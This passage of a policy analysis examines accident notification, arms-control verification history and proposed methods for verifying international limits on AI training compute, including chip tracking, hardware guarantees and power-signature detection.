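Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires states to report accidents that could spread significant radiation to another country. This duty has not ended disputes about what happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied any accident there. The amounts elsewhere in Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could argue that the convention did not require a report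 even if the scientists were right.

Disease outbreaks provide far more cases, because many countries have them and other governments often punish the country that reports one. SARS, a severe respiratory disease, first appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the World Health Organization (WHO) received an official report only in February 2003, after it had heard rumours and asked. Since 2007, international rules have required governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak could be an international emergency. The rules also allow the WHO to follow up on information from other sources without waiting for a government to report.

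A country can still be harmed by reporting a danger promptly. In November 2021, South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for having good scientists.

Ramanan Laxminarayan, Julian Reif and Anup Malani looked for this effect in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), a statistical study of meningitis reports by African countries to the WHO from 1966 to 2002. Their concern was that trade and travel restrictions discourage reporting. A 1987 outbreak linked to the hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, led to stricter vaccination requirements for pilgrims, starting in 1988. Fewer countries reported meningitis after that. The fall was larger among countries that had reported relatively few cases in earlier years, which probably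 found it easier not to report.

After a large epidemic in 1996, the incentive shifted towards reporting. A new international programme began supplying vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting rose among countries that had previously reported none.

The study has limits as evidence about secrecy. A vaccination rule is a milder penalty than a trade ban, and vaccinated pilgrims may have brought home less disease, which would also reduce reports. Health services may have got better at finding cases by the late 1990s. Still, the two changes in reporting fit the idea that governments weigh the expected harms and benefits of reporting.

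The result also points to a remedy. If B is the help a government receives for reporting, the reporting condition becomes

(p0 − p1) × L + B > D.

In the earlier example of the jammable drone, a full warning left the United States 20 units worse off than silence, so help worth more than 20 units would make warning the better choice. For an AI accident, the help might be technical assistance in containing a runaway system, or a promise not to use the report as a reason for sanctions. Rewards for warning could matter more for AI than they did for missiles, because many AI accidents would begin inside a company's computers, where rivals have no equivalent of the satellites that detect missile launches.

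### Why an honest explanation may not be believed

A government that has attacked on purpose may also say that it was an accident, in order to delay retaliation or test the other side's defences without facing consequences. The government that receives this message therefore has to judge how likely a deliberate attacker would have been to send it.

Suppose a Chinese commander sees an American drone cross a boundary and thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington sent it across deliberately. If Washington would apologise 90% of the time whether or not the crossing was deliberate, an apology should leave the estimate at 20%. If Washington would apologise after 90% of accidents but only 30% of deliberate crossings, an apology should lower the estimate to about 8%, and silence should raise it to about 64%.

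If a government reliably reports its accidents, other states will be more alarmed when it doesn't report an incident, which gives it a further reason to report. But a government that crosses a boundary on purpose can reason the same way and apologise as if it were an accident. The more often it does this, the less an apology reassures other states. A good reputation helps only if the government would lose more than it gained by sending a false apology.

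After the BrahMos accident, Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, and India refused. An investigation could have supported India's account, but it might also have revealed how India stores and launches its missiles. India later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Alberque and colleagues report that some Pakistani leaders still maintain that the launch was a deliberate provocation or a test. An earlier hotline call would have shown that India was willing to speak before it had to, but it would not have proved that nobody ordered the launch.

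China's account of its balloon met similar disbelief. Before the balloon reached the Atlantic, the Chinese foreign ministry expressed regret and said that wind had blown a civilian weather craft off course. American officials were sure it was a surveillance balloon. Several months later, Milley said that American intelligence agencies thought it had not collected intelligence over the United States, and that high winds could have carried it there. China may therefore have told the truth about the wind, but Washington did not believe what it said about the balloon's purpose.

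Advance notice of a missile test has an advantage over an explanation afterwards because the receiver can check it. If Russia announces that a missile will land in a certain part of the Pacific, American radar operators can see within minutes whether it is heading there. The check is less reliable when one notice covers several launches, as India and Pakistan allow, because an attacker could hide a strike among the tests. It fails if the notice never reaches the people watching the radar, as reportedly happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

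### Why success is hard to measure

The cases below compare what governments had promised with what they did.

| Event | Written duty to warn the other side? | Did a message get through? | Did the receiver believe it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight towards the USS *Liberty*, 1967 | No | Yes, by hotline | Apparently |
| Invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | No | Yes, by hotline | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | No binding duty | Only after Sweden had detected fallout | Foreign governments already had their own evidence |
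| Aircraft collision near Hainan, 2001 | A duty to consult, with no deadline for answering calls | After about twelve hours | Each side blamed the other |
| Indian missile, 2022 | No, because it was a cruise missile | After about two days | Some Pakistani leaders did not |
| Chinese balloon, 2023 | No | A public statement, but no call between defence chiefs | No |
| Oreshnik launch, 2024 | Probably not | Yes, about 30 minutes ahead | Apparently |

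Governments clearly broke a written duty to warn in very few of these cases. A count of violations would therefore miss most of the failures in the table, as well as the two messages that seem to have worked. Governments have a good record of keeping these agreements partly because the agreements require so little.

Negotiators have tried to require more. In 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share information from their early-warning systems, and in 2000 their governments signed a plan for a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side around the clock. The centre never opened because the two sides disagreed about missile defence, funding and legal liability. Nobody counts it as a broken notification agreement, since it never operated, but leaving out such failures makes risk reduction look easier than it is.

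Secrecy also distorts the record. Governments classify most crisis communications, as Ruhl notes. Two officials who settle a misunderstanding by telephone may both want to keep it quiet, while an official whose call goes unanswered has reason to complain in public. The public record may therefore make hotlines look less useful than they are. Compliance with accident-reporting agreements, by contrast, looks better than it is, because accidents that governments successfully hide never enter the record.

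Comparing crises in which leaders used a hotline with those in which they did not would also be misleading, because leaders are more likely to use one when they are frightened. Crises with hotline messages would therefore tend to be more dangerous than those without, even if every message helped.

The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the hotline worked. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear war would have been 0.2% a year without a hotline, and that the hotline halved it. The chance of avoiding such a war for sixty years would be about 89% without the hotline and 94% with it, so avoiding war would be likely either way. The messages from a single crisis can be more informative, because historians can sometimes see what a leader feared before a message arrived and what he decided afterwards.

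## Whether arms limits have needed inspection

The record only partly supports the usual view that limits on weapons, unlike hotline agreements, will fail without inspectors. The superpowers kept to a limit on missile launchers that they checked mainly by satellite, but the Soviet Union secretly broke a ban on biological weapons. Letting inspectors in may also expose a state's secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

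### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, when both should gain by agreeing to the outcome they expect from an arms race and saving the money they would spend on weapons. They argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can end the secrecy by letting its rival inspect its arms.

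In their model, state B might arm and state A wants to prevent it. In each period A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to try to arm. An attempt costs c and succeeds with probability λ, and everyone can see a success. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B allows monitoring. A can reward restraint with a larger share and withdraw the reward if it catches B cheating. A deal can hold only if

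δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

Here S is the surplus A and B create by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much better off B would be if it got the new weapons than if A caught it, and δ is again the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose δ is 0.9, each attempt costs 1, G is 40, and without a deal B would keep trying to arm until it succeeded. The surplus is then the cost of those attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the surplus is about 6.9, and A needs to detect only about 8% of failed attempts. If the chance is 10%, the surplus falls to about 5.3 and A needs to detect about 50%, so a state that can build a weapon twice as fast may need much closer monitoring.

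Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If A can meet it with spies and satellites, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. The inspectors must not learn so much about B's weaknesses that A would do better by attacking or outbuilding B than by keeping the deal.

For example, suppose A needs a 50% chance of detecting a violation by B, and its satellites provide 30%. If B can safely allow inspections that raise the chance to 60%, a deal is possible. But if B builds secret radars in the factory to be inspected, and can safely allow only enough inspection to raise the chance to 40%, there is no deal, even though both would gain from one.

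Without this trade-off, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm just as it would have without a deal, so a breakout would leave A no worse off. This assumes that the deal has not slowed A's response. A country that has closed its shipyards or broken up its research teams to comply may respond more slowly than if it had never signed.

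### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings, starting with Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Full inspections would have needed to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

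Recordings of Saddam's meetings, captured after the invasion, show that he and his officials discussed this danger. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. This claim is harder to accept, because an American government that wanted Saddam gone might not have rewarded him for disarming.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription let armies expand quickly, so reliable checks would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that if inspectors revealed the shortages,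 France would stop relying on Britain's promise to help it against Germany.

The CIA noted in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its own territory until the late 1980s. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union accepted them in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they posed no threat to its military secrets. This suggests that Moscow did not object to inspection on principle.

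The theory fits all three settings, but officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also object to spying. In 1964, Moscow rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers. It objected to inspections, but the freeze would also have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. The private British, American and Iraqi records are better evidence than negotiators' public statements.

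### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

The trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to two properties of a technology. One is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The other is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces, while inspectors at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products.

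Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Because some of these technologies changed over time, they studied 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and artillery: limits that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
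| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Production of nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and recent space technology: almost no limits |

States agreed on limits without any cooperative monitoring in eight cases in the top-right group. These cases contradict the usual view that limits need inspectors, but they do not show that every state complied.

Space weapons help separate the effect of technology from that of politics. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for verification, because American officials thought they could tell Soviet satellites from orbiting bombs. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses used satellites for many more purposes. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989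 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The first attempt was already stalling when they signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, so bad relations alone cannot explain the failure.

Satellites had also become far more useful by then, so each side had more to lose from a limit even if it could have kept its secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's measure of how widely states use a technology partly reflects how much they value it, which makes it hard to tell how much of the failure came from fear of inspectors.

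Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the bottom-right group. They suggest agreeing on how states behave instead of what they build, because other states can observe the effects of behaviour without seeing inside a system. However, states would usually learn of a breach only after it had done harm.

### Two limits without verification

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but set up no inspection system. The United States gave up little by signing, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation of tens of thousands of people that claimed to develop civilian medicines and vaccines.

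In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but neither satellites nor seismometers could show what scientists were growing inside a laboratory. The best information came from people who had worked in the Soviet weapons programme, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992.

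This is the clearest case for the usual view, and the R Street Institute is right to use it as a warning. But it doesn't show that governments could simply have added inspectors. According to a history of the Soviet programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons. It did so even after learning about the Soviet programme.

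The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 turned out better. On 27 September, without waiting for a treaty, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, Yeltsin added to them in January 1992, and neither side asked for inspections.

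The two governments carried out much of what they had promised. The United States dismantled the last of its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. By May 1992, Russia had brought home the Soviet tactical weapons from the other former republics. It later said it had cut its tactical stockpile by three quarters, but it never published the starting number. Outside estimates for 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000 warheads, so a three-quarters cut could have left anywhere from about 3,000 to more than 5,000. American officials have accused Russia of keeping warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate. Russia has replied that the promises were political and not legally binding.

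Both governments had their own reasons to act in 1991. Short-range missiles in Germany had lost most of their purpose as Soviet control of eastern Europe collapsed, and both governments feared that someone might steal or seize warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. Much of the bargain was therefore self-enforcing at first. It became less so when Russia, with weaker conventional forces, began to see more use for tactical nuclear weapons, and by then the United States had no agreed way to check how many Russia still had.

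### Limits that rivals checked from outside

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size and total tonnage of large warships, and the London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller ones. Neither treaty provided for inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that the British, American and French governments thought nobody could hide a capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) because it was so big and took so long to build. The Admiralty admitted that it could miss small excesses in tonnage but expected to notice large ones. Several Japanese cruisers were about a tenth heavier than the treaty allowed.

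Japan announced its withdrawal from the naval treaty in December 1934 and remained bound by it until the end of 1936. Inspectors in its shipyards would not have kept it in the treaty. The naval evidence therefore does not support R Street's claim that the treaty failed, like the ban on biological weapons, because cheating was easy and hard to verify.

R Street's point that the other signatories had planned around the limits is partly true. The United States began its first new battleship, the *North Carolina*, in October 1937, about a week before Japan began the *Yamato*, so Japan did not gain a head start in construction. But the Americans designed the *North Carolina* to weigh 35,000 tons, under a 1936 treaty that Japan had refused to sign, while the *Yamato* weighed about 65,000. Japan also hid its plans well enough that American intelligence did not learn the true size of the *Yamato*'s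 guns until late in the war.

The American navy was weak in smaller ships because Congress had not paid for all the cruisers, destroyers and submarines the treaties allowed. The case therefore supports a narrower warning than R Street's. A country that accepts a limit should keep the ability to respond if its partner leaves, as Coe and Vaynman's model assumes it will.

The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to check from outside. Aircraft could collect fallout from tests in the atmosphere, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet officials regarded compulsory visits as espionage. By early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered up to three inspections a year, while the United States had lowered its demand to seven and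 doubted the Senate would accept fewer.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have made detection certain. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Better seismometers might have helped more than four extra inspections. If they had ruled out all but ten of the tremors, three inspections would have had a 30% chance and seven a 70% chance.

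The governments instead banned all tests except those underground, without providing for inspections, and the treaty is still in force. The superpowers gave up less than this suggests, because they went on to conduct hundreds of underground tests. Some of these leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty forbids, and each side complained about the other's leaks but stayed in the treaty.

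The limits in SALT I also depended on what each side could see. The failed 1964 freeze would have limited missiles and required inspections. The 1972 agreement limited launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count. Each side also promised not to deliberately hide anything the other needed to see by satellite to check compliance.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles mattered too. American satellites had already identified the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles. By the early 1970s only its missiles stood in silos, so American analysts could easily tell them apart from its space rockets. Both explanations are plausible, since analysts needed photographs of the missile bases and a way to recognise them.

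SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried, which the governments might also have wanted to control. The United States was replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried three, so the number of warheads kept rising while both sides stayed within the agreement.

### Inspectors under the INF Treaty

Satellites alone were not enough to verify the INF Treaty of 1987, because it covered missiles that crews could move at night. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States and could demand to visit factories that worked on stealth aircraft, or even a plant that made Froot Loops cereal. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

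The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had made the banned SS-20 missile and planned to go on making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles shared a first stage but had different second stages. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage through the missile's container. This made the trade-off less severe, because inspectors learned whether the missile was legal but little about how it worked.

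Soviet leaders also came to believe they had less to lose from inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the armed forces but do little to change the balance of power.

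By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Without inspectors, the United States had still found what it considered a breach, but it could not make Russia give up the missile. Inspectors might have found the missile sooner, but only if the treaty had let them visit the places where Russia was making or testing it.

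### When states choose close monitoring

These cases do not explain why governments sometimes accept intrusive inspections from a rival they deeply distrust. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that this depends on how sure each side is of what the other will do. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and finds that political upheaval inside a country can make agreements more likely, because rivals become less certain of how that country will act.

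The effect of uncertainty depends on what states believed before. States that trusted each other may have relied on an informal understanding. When they become less sure of each other, they write it down and add light monitoring, which Vaynman calls hedging. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. When they become less sure that the other side will cheat, they may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

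Suppose an agreement is worth 10 if the rival keeps it. If the rival cheats, the loss is 20 without monitoring, 10 with light monitoring and 2 with intensive monitoring. Light monitoring itself reduces the agreement's value by 1, and intensive monitoring reduces it by 3, including the harm from the secrets it exposes. The table gives the expected value of each choice, compared with 0 for no agreement.

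| Chance that the rival will cheat | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | **8.5** | 8 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 4 | **5** | 4.6 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | **1** |
| 90% | −17 | −9 | −3.8 |

At 90%, the state is better off signing nothing, while at 50% it should sign, but only with intensive monitoring. The INF Treaty fits this pattern. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials were trying to work out how the Iran–Contra scandal and Reagan's declining popularity would affect American policy.

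Vaynman's argument is about when states sign agreements, but political upheaval can also end agreements already in force. Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the naval treaties to political changes in Germany and Japan.

### Which limits lasted without inspectors

The limits that lasted seem to differ from those that did not in whether a rival could see a serious breach from outside and whether a party still wanted what it had given up.

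| Limit | Could a rival see a serious breach without inspectors? | Did a party still want what it had given up? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Yes | Japan did by 1934 | Japan left openly |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Less than before, since it could test underground | Still in force |
| SALT I launcher limits, 1972 | Yes | Less than before, since it could add warheads | Both sides kept to it past its expiry in 1977 |
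| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | No | The Soviet Union did | Secret breach on a large scale |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Mostly no | Not at first | Largely carried out, with disputes over the rest |
| INF Treaty after inspections ended in 2001 | Eventually | Russia apparently did | The United States accused Russia of a breach and left |

A state can therefore do without inspectors if it can monitor its rival from outside, or if the rival no longer wants the weapon. The second condition is less dependable because a government can change its mind in secret. Outside monitoring does not stop a rival from abandoning the agreement, but it gives the monitoring state time to respond.

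Agreements can also survive some cheating. Egel and Vaynman point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that SALT II and the ABM Treaty both survived Soviet violations, and that the superpowers still went on to negotiate the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had encrypted missile test data and built the radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the United States discovered both while it could still respond. By contrast, the Soviet Union had been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade by the time Pasechnik described its biological weapons programme.

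## Whether limits on AI could be checked

A training run is harder to see from orbit than a missile silo, because it happens inside a building that may look like any other data centre. To check a limit on training, a verifier would have to know where the other side's AI chips are, what they are doing, and whether it has undeclared ones. How hard this is depends heavily on how much computation the limit allows.

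### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a slightly more cautious figure than the one used above for an H100. It then does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Dividing a run's total operations by that number gives the number of chips needed to finish in 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 such chips use about 10 megawatts (MW) of power. The figures below are based on these estimates.

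| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Chips needed for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 7,900 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 80 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run completed in 100 days at one site would need well over 10 MW. Spread over a year, the same run would need only about 8 MW, which might be too little for satellites to detect reliably. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket, so a satellite would be very unlikely to detect it. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would depend almost entirely on other methods.

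### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Each country would declare its AI data centres and list every chip in a registry. Inspectors would check the identity of a random sample, then install cameras and controlled gates so nobody could carry chips out unnoticed. None of this needs new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The visits would also show a rival how much computing power each site has.

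Chips could also help prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. This method gives only a rough position, and it fails if somebody extracts the key, because another device could then sign replies in the chip's place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government.

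*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method more favorably, as highly feasible with existing technology. However, it covers export controls, where the cheat may be a smuggler with far fewer resources than a state. It suggests that enforcing these controls would be a good trial for tools that later agreements could use. But the Chinese government may not welcome a tool that the US government first used to keep chips out of China.

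New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 0.14% of the world's chips, and one of 10²⁴ needs about 0.0014%.

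Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better. But even a very good registry could easily miss 290 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computation, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical.

A secret project also needs its staff to keep quiet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These need little new technology, and defectors such as Pasechnik have exposed secret programmes before. If each insider has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, a secret shared by 300 people has a 95% chance of getting out within the year, compared with 18% for one shared by 20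 people. This method therefore also works better against large projects.

### Finding out what known chips are doing

A nuclear inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that calculations leave no such trace on a chip. Inspectors who only count chips therefore cannot tell what the operator has used them for. The operator would have to keep records of that use, and the inspectors would need a way to test those records.

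Scher and Thiergart describe this as a form of accounting. The operator declares what its chips have been doing, and the verifier checks whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips has 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. A 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 69 million, so the verifier can rule one out at that site once the operator has accounted for just over 71% of the time. A 10²⁴ FLOP run takes about 0.7 million, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.7%.

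To test the records, the verifier could choose some of the declared work and have it rerun in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results matched. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. But Scher and Thiergart call building such a data centre "a tall order", and the centre would need the operator's code and models, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets.

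*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would make it harder to falsify records afterwards. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a fingerprint (a hash) of the data passing through. The verifier would keep the fingerprints, which do not reveal the data, and the operator would keep the data. If the verifier later asked to check some of the data, the operator could not substitute other data without changing the fingerprint. An optical splitter would let the operator see everything the verifier received.

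This device would not prevent a secret training run, but it should make it hard to send the finished model out through the cables unnoticed. It would do nothing about undeclared data centres. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Restricting the wiring between chips would be simpler. Thousands of chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers written questions sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. A single group would need about 62 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only 226 days for one of 10²⁴. The slow connections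 would also hinder permitted work such as generating video, and they would stop working as a limit if developers learned to train with less communication.

The most ambitious proposal is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would put a secure processor next to each AI chip and seal both in a case. The processor would monitor data going in and out of the chip and block forbidden work, such as joining a training run above the limit. It could do this without sending details to a rival. If someone tampered with the case, the chip would disable itself.

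Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want hardware that can prevent violations, partly because inspectors might arrive too late to stop one. Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a dangerous AI system.

Each government would also have to believe that the other had not hidden a weakness in the device. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. They also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would still have to track older chips that lacked the device.

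A flexHEG would enforce a limit as well as verify it. China and the United States would each be fitting their own data centres with equipment that could shut them down if the rules changed, so both would presumably insist on a veto over new rules.

### What the power experiments found

Several studies in 2026 tested a cheaper source of information, the electricity that chips use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work, five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

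They then disguised training in four ways and tested whether a detector could catch each disguise when it was built without examples of that disguise. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, until an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. Chips also report their own power use, but those readings pass through the operator's software, which could be used to forge them.

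*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method in which the verifier records a chip's supply current during permitted work and later flags anything that looks different. The verifier therefore does not have to guess how an operator might cheat. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including disguised training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

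At that rate, 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to look for patterns across many chips. The method also depends on the first recording containing only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that it is failing.

A single meter for a whole building would be easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of checks. The most effective disguise they tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute checks,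 but with a full day of readings they still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

In small experiments, that disguise also increased the computation needed for training by 93–267%. If the same increase applied to a 10²⁶ run, the developer would need between 56,000 and 106,000 chips instead of 29,000, which would make the site easier to find by satellite. This is encouraging, but Scher and Thiergart think verification should aim to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. The two hardware studies each covered only one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data, so none of this shows how well the methods would work in a real data centre.

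| Method | What it could detect | What a rival might learn | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites | Large data centres | Where they are | In use, but unreliable below about 10 MW |
| Inspections and cameras | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Number, type and layout of chips | Possible now |
| Location signals | Chips that have moved | Their rough position | Two to four years away on Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate; a 2026 assessment is more optimistic |
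| Re-running declared work | False records | Code and models, if the trusted site leaks | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Slow connections between groups | Cabling that would allow a large run | The cabling | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Network fingerprints | Undeclared results leaving a site | Very little, if the device works as designed | Design only |
| Power sensors | Training on known chips | Possibly details of a model | Tested on single chips and in simulation |
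| FlexHEGs | Forbidden work, which they would also block | Little, unless there is a hidden weakness | One to two years to develop and another to produce and fit, on the 2024 estimate |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Anything the staff reveal | Possible now |

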